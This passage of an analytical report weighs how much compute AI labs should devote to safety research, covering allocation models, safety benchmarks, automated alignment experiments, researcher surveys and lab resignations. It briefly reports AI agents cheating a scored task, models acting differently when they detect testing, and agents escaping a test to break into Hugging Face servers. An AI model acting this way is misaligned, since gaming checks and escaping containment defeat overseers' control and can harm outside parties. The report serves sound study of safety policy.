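| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| R&D with minimal capability benefits | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the freed compute goes to customers. The share for R&D with minimal capability benefits, the closest category to safety research, rises from 4 to 11 percent. The shares for classifiers and customers grow by almost the same factor, about 2.7, so the 11 percent seems to come from scaling everything else up equally. It should not be read as an estimate of how much safety research a lab should do.

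The limit on capability research is the key number in this plan. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. Lifland mentions a 10 percent cap as another example.

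Under a proposal from the think tank IFP, labs would have a reason to shift compute and staff towards customers or safety only once automated AI research crossed a risk threshold. This avoids giving up progress before the danger is real, but someone has to notice in time that a lab has crossed it.

### A share from a model

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Li Gan calculates a safety share for a single lab when a regulator controls all of its compute use. In Gan's race model, by contrast, labs could respond to a 25 percent safety share by going faster. Gan assumes that at full speed the lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, and keeps the race model's 18 months and 75 percent risk.

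The regulator tries to minimize the risk within two limits. No new capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the lab. Customers may also lose no more than a fixed amount of service, which Gan calls the service budget. In the main case, this budget is 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

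The value of the service grows with the square root of the compute behind it, so the first cuts hurt customers least. To lose exactly 11.5 percent of the value, customers have to keep

45% × (1 − 0.115)² ≈ 35.2% of compute

This frees almost 10 percentage points and raises the safety share to 14.8 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent.

Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the lab learns from watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety. Tripling that share to 14.8 percent therefore speeds up learning by only 36 percent, but the extra knowledge accumulates.

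Gan sets how much the knowledge helps by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The calculation is careful, but it uses figures that the AI Futures Project offered only as an example, and for a risk cap. Gan acknowledges that applying them to a pause is a modelling choice.

### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

Taking compute for safety from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days per percentage point, while taking it from customers causes no delay. As in the race model, the extra time to learn outweighs the longer exposure to danger, so a point taken from research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers.

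But delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better AI and for the compute that the lab no longer needs for capability research after the takeoff period. If customers can use all of that compute, their share jumps to 95 percent at the end, so each month of delay is a large loss to them. It is then better to take the safety compute from customers. If they can't use more than their original 45 percent, the lab should take compute from capability research as well. The break-even point is a final customer share of 63.5 percent.

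The answer also depends on how much compute capability research already uses. A lab that uses more than 64 percent of its compute for capability research loses little speed by giving up a percentage point, so research should contribute any compute that customers can use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 73 percent, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. This is probably right for Anthropic, but free users are customers too, and if they use enough compute, the research share could be below 64 percent.

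The same accounts suggest that the earlier estimate of Anthropic's safety compute, 3.6 percent of its compute spending, may be slightly low. That estimate assumed that R&D took 60 percent of the spending and that 6 percent of the R&D portion went to safety. If R&D took 73 percent instead, safety's share would be 4.4 percent.

### Early or late?

A lab removes more risk with the same service budget if it spends most of its safety compute early, because what it learns early protects against every later danger. Customers also lose less from an early cut in service, because the lab's models are weaker then and it has fewer chips to serve them with.

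| How the lab spends the service budget | Safety share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, no extra safety | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 58% |
| One change | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% |
| Share set separately for each of twelve stages of capability | More than a third, falling to 5% | 51% |

"Early" here refers to the level of capability. In the third row, the lab cuts its safety share when AI is 30 percent of the way to the end point. On Gan's formulas, this happens after 12 of the 18 months, because research speeds up so much. Over the whole takeoff, the lab uses about 14 percent of its compute for safety, slightly less than with a constant share, and still ends up with lower risk.

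If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the best early plan lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases, the plan removes about half of the total hazard.

The case for using safety compute early rests on the questionable assumption that AI won't make safety research more productive. In Gan's main case, better AI makes capability research ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff period, but a given safety share produces no more knowledge at the end than at the start. The AI Futures Project expects time late in the period to be much more valuable, because more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than about three times as productive to reverse the result. If AI speeds up safety research anywhere near as much as capability research, it could be better to save more of the compute for later.

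### What the service budget decides in advance

The 14.8 percent safety share follows from the service budget, which Gan describes as a policy setting. A larger budget gives a larger share. In the table, capability research stays at 50 percent, and all the extra compute for safety comes out of customers' share.

| Service budget | Left for customers | Safety share | Risk with a constant share | Risk with early spending |
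|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 35.2% | 14.8% | 58% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 19.3% | 30.7% | 41% | 36% |
| 69.1% | 4.3% | 45.7% | 31% | 30% |

(The shares in the last two rows come from the same square-root formula.)

A social planner would choose between these rows by weighing the lost service against the reduction in risk. Gan's regulator doesn't make that comparison. With a budget of 11.5 percent, it picks the same safety share whether the risk at full speed is 5 percent or 75 percent, whereas a planner would give up more service when the risk is higher.

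The fixed budget also helps explain why uncertainty about safety research matters so little in the model. Gan finds that, as long as safety work doesn't also improve capabilities, a regulator loses at most 0.15 percentage points at this budget by committing to constant shares before knowing how productive the research is. The uncertainty would matter much more to a planner, because productivity affects how much service is worth giving up.

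A rough calculation suggests that a planner would choose a larger safety budget. Raising the share from 11.5 to 34.5 percent deprives customers of about four more months' worth of AI services and, with early spending, lowers the risk by 15 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone and the rest of a person's life is worth 180 years of consumption, as in Jones's simple calculation, that reduction is worth 27 years of consumption per person. Even if the risk at full speed were only 5 percent, the same increase would lower it by about one percentage point, worth 21 months of consumption per person.

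The cost would outweigh even the smaller benefit only if AI services were worth about five times everything people consume today. But this calculation relies on Gan's assumption about how well safety research works. It also leaves out the lab's finances, and a lab that cut off most of its customers might not be able to pay for its chips.

### Which targets rest on a calculation?

The proposals are easier to compare as shares of R&D, meaning safety and capability research together.

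| Proposal | Safety share as proposed | Safety's share of R&D | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third of AI R&D budgets | At least 33% | Judgement |
| ptd | 25% of compute | Depends on the lab | Analogy with nuclear plants |
| AI Futures Project | At least 25% of compute | At least 83% if capability research uses the remaining 5% | Judgement |
| Dean and Larsen | 11% of compute | 37% | Illustration |
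| Gan, constant share | 14.8% of compute | 23% | Calculation from a chosen service budget |

On this measure, the AI Futures Project asks for far more than Bengio and colleagues, although its stated share is a quarter and theirs is a third. Even the lowest figure, 23 percent, is nearly four times the 6 percent that Anthropic reported, though the definitions of safety work differ.

Only Gan calculated a share, and the result depends on a budget that Gan chose and on risk figures that the AI Futures Project made up for an example. Dean and Larsen estimated the delay from capping capability research, but not the best amount of safety research. The other targets are judgements about what would be a serious effort or what labs and governments might accept. Turning any of them into an estimate of the social optimum would require knowing how much risk another unit of safety research removes.

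## How much risk does extra safety effort remove?

Nobody has measured how much risk another unit of safety effort removes. Economists instead use assumptions that differ by a factor of hundreds. The existing evidence is indirect, such as how safety test scores change or how cheaply AI agents can solve a safety problem.

### Average and marginal returns

The average return on safety effort is everything it has achieved divided by everything it has cost. The marginal return is what the next unit of effort would add. A field can have a high average return and a low marginal one, for instance if it has already funded its best ideas and hired nearly everyone who can do the work. Conversely, a young field may achieve little with its first $100 million, because most of it goes on training people and building tools, and then achieve a lot with the next $100 million.

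Gan's takeoff model shows how far apart the two can be. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives the formula for how fast a lab learns about safety, compared with a lab that uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

The first half is the learning that needs no dedicated compute. Quadrupling the safety share therefore makes learning only 1.5 times as fast.

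| Safety share of compute | Speed of learning | Average per percentage point | Added by the next point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| 45% | 2.0 | 0.044 | 0.017 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 0.031 | 0.013 |

When a lab uses 5 percent of its compute for safety, the average return is four times the marginal return. Dividing the lab's safety progress by its safety compute would therefore give four times the actual return from the next chip. Even a lab that used all its compute for safety would make safety progress only 2.74 times as fast.

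The gain in speed depends heavily on how much learning needs dedicated compute. Quadrupling the share of dedicated compute would double the speed if all learning needed it, but would add only a tenth if 90 percent of learning needed none.

### What the models assume

Jones, Shulman and Thornley, and Gan make different assumptions about how much risk extra safety spending removes. We can compare these assumptions by the share of total risk that $10 billion would remove under each.

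| Source | Assumption | Share of the risk that $10 billion removes |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | A year's American GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75% | About 1/8,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley | $400 billion cuts the risk from 1.85% to 1.75% | About 1/700 |
| Gan | Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% of compute cuts the risk from 75% to 58% | About 1/25 |

Gan doesn't put a price on compute, so the last row is a rough conversion. It assumes that three labs each start the takeoff period spending $40 billion a year on compute, Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026, and that their spending grows as fast as their compute. Under these assumptions, the extra safety compute costs about $60 billion over 18 months.

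The most optimistic assumption is about 300 times the most pessimistic. Some of the difference may be real, because a dollar could do more during a dangerous takeoff than in an ordinary year, and because Shulman and Thornley's money goes mostly to preventing pandemics. But none of the three figures comes from data on what safety work has achieved. Gan chose both halves of the learning formula as illustrations, and also assumes that a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, a number fitted to the AI Futures Project's made-up example.

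*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows what can go wrong if that number is too high. Suppose a regulator promises that the hazard will stay below about 1.6 percent a month per lab and that no new capability will arrive more than a year late. In the scenario, the most capable model's hazard would be 57 times the limit without any safety knowledge. If all compute goes to safety research, the hazard halves every 2.9 months, so getting below the limit takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, it takes at least 34 months, and no plan can keep both promises.

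### Why test scores are a poor guide

Researchers could replace these assumptions with evidence of how much safer models have become as labs spent more on safety. They have built many safety benchmarks, or standard tests, for this purpose. But a model may score better on these only because it has become more capable.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often this happens. They combined a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then correlated the models' ranking on each safety benchmark with their capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are reversed.

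| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |

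Capability tests correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the first three benchmarks track capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. If a lab doubles its safety team and its TruthfulQA score goes up, training a bigger model might have produced most of the gain anyway. Sycophancy scores can instead understate the effect of safety work, because more capable models were more sycophantic. A lab whose score stayed level as its models became more capable may have done useful work.

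These correlations don't prove that safety work achieved nothing on the first three benchmarks. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, and the study can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of safety training.

Later studies mostly find a weaker link between capability and safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general quality. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found less misconduct in newer models than in older ones in five of nine product families, and more in the other four. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 was clearly more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but scored slightly worse on avoiding harm.

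The answer can also depend on how a benchmark is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which models judge whether an AI agent's actions were unsafe. Models' main scores on this test correlated at 0.76 with their scores on a standard test of knowledge, but the share of harmless cases they recognised correlated at only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the main score.

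*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety-specific training made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. So safety work reduces vulnerability, at least to the failures that people know how to test.

Even a perfect benchmark wouldn't measure the risk of catastrophe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that a score of 99.9 percent is less informative than the 0.1 percent of cases the model failed. A lab might eliminate 90 percent of a model's failures and barely lower the risk if the rest include the ones that could lead to disaster.

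### What $18,000 bought

Experiments can avoid the problem with capability by applying different methods to the same model. Anthropic published the best-known recent example in April 2026. It also reports the cost of making progress on one safety problem, how people could supervise AI that is smarter than they are.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labelled examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learned from those labels. The larger model scored 0 percent if it did no better than the small model, and 100 percent if it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

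Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 23 percent. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 97 percent. The agents cost about $18,000. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800. So the agents got about four times the result for roughly the same money, not counting the human researchers' computing costs.

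The result only partly carried over to other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 94 percent on mathematics and 47 percent on coding, where it still did twice as well as the best human-tuned method. The second-best method scored 75 percent on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes this in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 78 percent, so the best method may still work on a commercial model.

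The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and told the larger model to pick it without consulting the teacher. Anthropic disqualified such entries, but the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so luck may account for a little of the 97 percent.

The experiment also suggests that extra researchers, human or artificial, add less if they all try the same thing. When the nine agents did not get different starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score, instead of more than four times.

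A follow-up in August tested a wider range of problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, and rejected any method that clearly made the model less capable. The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, and their methods also worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

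For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, their ideas closed 20 percent of the gap on average, while the agents' best method closed 85 percent. This comparison favors the agents, because they could test and revise about 150 methods and the researchers could not revise theirs. According to Anthropic, the agents beat the best human idea for deception by only 20 percent.

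This time the results on a commercial model were better. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of its gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

These experiments are good evidence that a little money can buy a lot of progress on problems that a computer can score. They are much weaker evidence about the average safety problem, because Anthropic chose the April problem for being unusually easy to automate. Nobody knows how much closing such a gap lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

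### Are researchers or ideas in short supply?

Wen and colleagues write that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them." This is one team's opinion, and they offer it as a reason to build automated researchers, but Coefficient Giving also reports seeing more promising projects than people to work on them.

A shortage of people lowers the marginal return to money in the short run. If a charity gives a safety group $1 million and the group hires someone from another safety group, the field gains little. The money may do more if it trains new researchers. It could also pay for AI agents, which cost about $4 an hour in the August study.

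Agents would relieve only part of the shortage. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from an experienced researcher's idea, so human ideas may not be the scarce input for easily measured problems. Wen and colleagues expect that designing tests agents can't cheat will become the scarce skill. If they are right, an extra dollar spent on good tests now brings a higher return than one spent on more experiments.

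### Does AI speed up safety research as much as capability research?

If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, a lab that keeps devoting the same share of its effort to safety will fall behind on safety. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the typical respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much as they would without it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true figure was probably somewhat lower. The estimate combines all the research teams, so it doesn't show whether safety researchers gained more or less than their colleagues.

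There are reasons to expect safety researchers to gain less than capability researchers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain that capability researchers can quickly train a model, test it and try again. Safety researchers can't give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results mean.

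Suppose, for example, that AI makes some research tasks ten times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. If it helps with 80 percent of capability work but only 40 percent of safety work, capability work goes 3.6 times as fast overall and safety work 1.6 times as fast.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry that more safety research could make a lab less safe. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make mistakes that human reviewers miss, and copies of the same model will tend to make the same ones. A lab could then collect many reassuring studies that share one hidden error, and release a dangerous model because of them.

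This warning is about work that is hard to check, and it applies less to the problems in Anthropic's two experiments. Success on those problems could also help with the ones that are harder to check. Anthropic hopes that better ways for weak models to supervise strong ones would make it possible to train agents to do research that people struggle to judge.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose several ways to find out whether safety research is keeping up. The cheapest is a regular staff survey that compares how much AI helps safety teams and other teams. Labs could also test AI on typical tasks from safety research and other research, but most existing tests cover software engineering, so labs would first need more tests for safety work. The most informative and expensive option is a controlled trial that compares people, AI, and people working with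 AI on the same tasks.

All three would show how fast the research is going, but not what more money or compute would add. To find out, a lab could give extra compute to half of its safety projects, chosen at random, and a year later ask outside experts to rate what every project had found, without telling them which got extra compute. The ratings could show whether a team with four times the compute learns 1.5 times as fast, as Gan assumes, or hardly any faster, though they wouldn't measure how far the hazard had fallen.

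## Do researchers and insiders think safety gets too little?

We lack measurements of how much risk extra safety effort removes, so the judgement of people who know the field may be the best substitute. Most AI researchers want society to give safety research more priority. Several people who left leading labs in 2026 went further and accused the labs of taking reckless risks. Neither group has estimated the size of the gap between actual and optimal effort.

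### What AI researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. The survey went out in October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) replied.

About half of the respondents, 1,329 people, were asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized." Seventy percent chose "more" or "much more".

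The question defined safety research as work mainly aimed at reducing AI's potential risks, beyond any reduction that comes from making AI more capable. Its examples included interpretability, long-term existential risks, and policy research on maximising AI's public benefits. Some respondents also saw an example about reducing bias, but this made no detectable difference to the answers.

People who worry about AI may have been more eager to reply. Of those who replied, 70 percent wanted safety to get more priority. Among everyone contacted, that view would lose its majority only if fewer than about 46 percent of those who didn't reply shared it. That is possible, but the difference between the two groups would be large. Grace and colleagues also kept the invitation vague about the subject and offered $50 for taking part, which should have brought in people without strong views on safety.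 Their checks for bias found nothing that would change the results much.

The bigger limitation is that "more" can mean almost any amount. A respondent who would raise safety's share of research from 2 to 3 percent gives the same answer as one who would raise it to 30 percent. The question also leaves out what society would give up in exchange.

Grace and colleagues also asked two questions that came closer to mentioning a trade-off, and the answers were less one-sided. One asked what speed of AI progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35 percent chose a slower pace than the current one while 38 percent chose a faster one. If the groups that got each question were similar, at least a third of researchers wanted more safety research but not slower progress.

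Respondents also answered questions about the problem of AI that does exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. A majority called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field, and a majority thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. For deciding where to put the next researcher, that answer matters more than how important the problem is. That answer covers only one safety problem, though, so it doesn't contradict the 70 percent.

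### How wording changes the risk

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question.

| What the question asked about | People who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
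| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Humans failing to control advanced AI, with this outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the third probability should be no higher than the first. Yet its median is twice as high, and the difference between the means is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a particular cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

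A factor of two matters a great deal in the economic models. Raising the risk from 5 to 10 percent roughly doubles the spending that Jones's corrected formula recommends, so a change of wording can be worth more than $2 trillion a year to the United States, even before asking whether the researchers are good forecasters. (Jones's risk is also for a single decade or so, while two of the three questions set no time limit.)

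Other groups are even easier to sway. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of some rare events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but their medians of 5 and 10 percent are better evidence that they take the danger seriously than of how large it is.

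### Have opinions moved?

In 2016, fewer than half of AI researchers wanted safety to get more priority. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 35 percent chose "more" and 12 percent "much more", while 41 percent wanted about the same as before. By 2019, 68 percent wanted more, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), though the paper cautions that different definitions of safety may explain part of the increase. In 2023 the share was 70 percent.

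But safety's share of papers at the main machine learning conferences grew fivefold between 2019 and 2023. If researchers had wanted only a modest increase in 2019, that growth should have satisfied many of them. Perhaps they wanted a much larger increase, or came to want more as AI improved. Many may also not have known how much safety research there was.

For the same reason, we can't tell from the 2023 answers whether researchers want more today. Safety's share of conference papers had passed 8 percent by 2026, so a researcher who would have been content with 5 percent in 2023 now has more than that. But AI has become far more capable, and the same person may now want 20 percent. No published survey seems to have repeated the question since 2023.

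Newer expert surveys have mostly asked about priorities within safety. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts which risks should come first. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists rated 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability, meaning how much progress is possible. The question about society's priorities leaves out tractability, but more money would achieve little if every important area were intractable.

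Surveys of the public have used still other questions. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. These results don't show whether support fell, because students at one university are so different from voters. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey that did mention a trade-off, 80 percent of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

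No lab appears to have published a survey of whether its staff think safety gets too few resources. In a useful survey, staff would say anonymously how they would divide the lab's next 100 units of compute. Without such surveys, most of what outsiders know about opinion inside the labs comes from people who have quit.

### Resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic

When Jan Leike, co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities. Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

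Leike's complaint was partly about his team's access to compute, and other people familiar with the team backed it up when they spoke to Fortune. This makes his resignation better evidence about resources than most of the resignations that followed.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company "is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on them, not that it was fake. People at the labs see the dangers, in this account, but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop.

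Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), replied that he agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This was his personal view, but it carries some weight because he admitted a serious weakness despite having an obvious reason to defend his employer's record.

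Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon's resignation became news. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that competition pushes every leading lab to "underinvest in safety" because falling behind would hurt it too much, which is almost the same explanation as in the economists' race models. He adds that labs that agreed to hold back together could face antitrust lawsuits. Benton also writes that Hubinger, his former manager, has worked on these dangers for almost a decade, since long before language models made money. That counts against the suspicion that talk of extinction is advertising.

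### Robinson's complaint about speed

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had overseen safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, according to Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026).

Robinson described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, but he criticized the way they work. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that the stakes of each error grow as AI becomes more capable (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He told Simon (2026) that the "culture is broken" (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and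 security practices (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026).

Both could be right, since a company can improve its practices every month while the dangers grow faster. Robinson's complaint is mostly about time and procedure, which a bigger research budget might not fix. He wants labs to copy nuclear power and aviation, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. Three independent checks that each miss one serious failure in ten would together miss only one in a thousand, but a lab used to fixing problems after launch may see the third check as a waste of time.

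The layers work this well only if they fail for different reasons. Robinson himself warns that AI models increasingly recognise when people are testing them and may behave differently afterwards, which could defeat several checks at once. Nuclear power's level of care also need not be the social optimum for AI, because a planner would still have to decide whether each extra layer is worth the delay.

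### Three disputed dismissals

On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers disagree. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, but he said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR as an outside evaluator after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The three said in a letter that they removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers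 in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the policies and the messages. A company may have good reasons to protect confidential information even from a trusted evaluator, but managers can also enforce confidentiality rules selectively against people who annoy them. Either way, the firings are weak evidence about whether OpenAI spends too little on safety.

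The three researchers fear that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If so, the silence of those who remain is weaker evidence that they agree with the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

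### Who leaves and who stays

The number of resignations is weak evidence of how many people agree with those who resign. Suppose five of a lab's 5,000 employees quit in protest in one year. This could happen if 1 percent of the staff think safety gets far too little and one in ten of them leaves, or if half of the staff think so and one in 500 of them leaves.

Employees who stay have money at stake. According to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and many employees own shares. They may sincerely believe their work is responsible and still find that belief convenient. Giving up a well-paid job is evidence that someone means what they say, though weaker evidence if they have already earned enough shares to be rich.

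People who leave can have interests too. Benton was about to join METR, which gets more work when labs accept more outside scrutiny. Safety researchers may overrate their own field, as specialists tend to do, and more spending on it would improve their careers. Coxon is an exception, because he worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a more capable model, and said he was leaving the industry. The 2023 survey is even less open to this objection, since safety researchers wrote only a tiny fraction of the papers at the main conferences.

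Insiders deserve the most trust on what they can see and outsiders can't. A researcher knows whether managers refused a request for chips, or whether a launch went ahead on schedule after testers asked for another week. Working at a lab helps much less in predicting whether AI will kill everyone within ten years. Coxon and Hubinger know today's systems well, but that forecast also depends on future inventions, governments and rival companies.

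Insiders can also think too little is being done on safety while judging today's AI fairly harmless. Hubinger himself rates current models as low-risk, according to a September 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methods in Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. These judgements weaken the case for withdrawing current models, but they are less relevant to research meant for much more capable models, because that research has to start years before anyone needs the results.

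Some people in the industry are also more optimistic about those future models. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that "human willpower is capable of figuring out how to safely scale these models". But Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024, told her he doesn't believe AI can be scaled safely. Kokotajlo still gives talks to lab employees and says the companies keep having the same internal discussion about whether to stop. Neither man's statement includes an estimate of what more safety work would achieve.

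### Would it help if safety staff quit?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, appealed to lab employees on 8 October. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that the labs have lowered the priority of safety research and that their safety teams aren't slowing a dangerous race enough. He grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also admits that he once played down the risks so he could continue work he loved.

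Bengio quotes Coxon as saying that colleagues who stayed had accepted that the race would happen, and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible even if they thought it might spiral out of control. Bengio wants such people to join organisations like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have promised it more than $200 million, but he says it lacks time and people. He therefore has an interest in recruiting them, though this doesn't make him wrong.

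His claim that labs have downgraded safety research is hard to check because he gives no figures. If he means that safety research has declined relative to capability research, there is too little public information to confirm or refute the claim.

A researcher who moves from a lab to a non-profit doesn't change the total number of people working on safety, at least at first. Whether the move helps depends on where that person would achieve more. Labs have the most advanced models and a lot of compute, while a non-profit can pursue work that no customer would pay for and publish results that embarrass a lab.

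Departures also change what labs have to do to keep their staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when someone accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a lab gets back part of the benefit of its safety effort through better recruits, which makes the shortfall smaller.

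Bengio's appeal could strengthen or weaken this pressure. A lab that fears losing good researchers has a reason to spend more on safety. But if everyone who cares about safety leaves permanently, whatever the lab does, the lab gains nothing by trying to please them.

### A chief executive who wants to slow down

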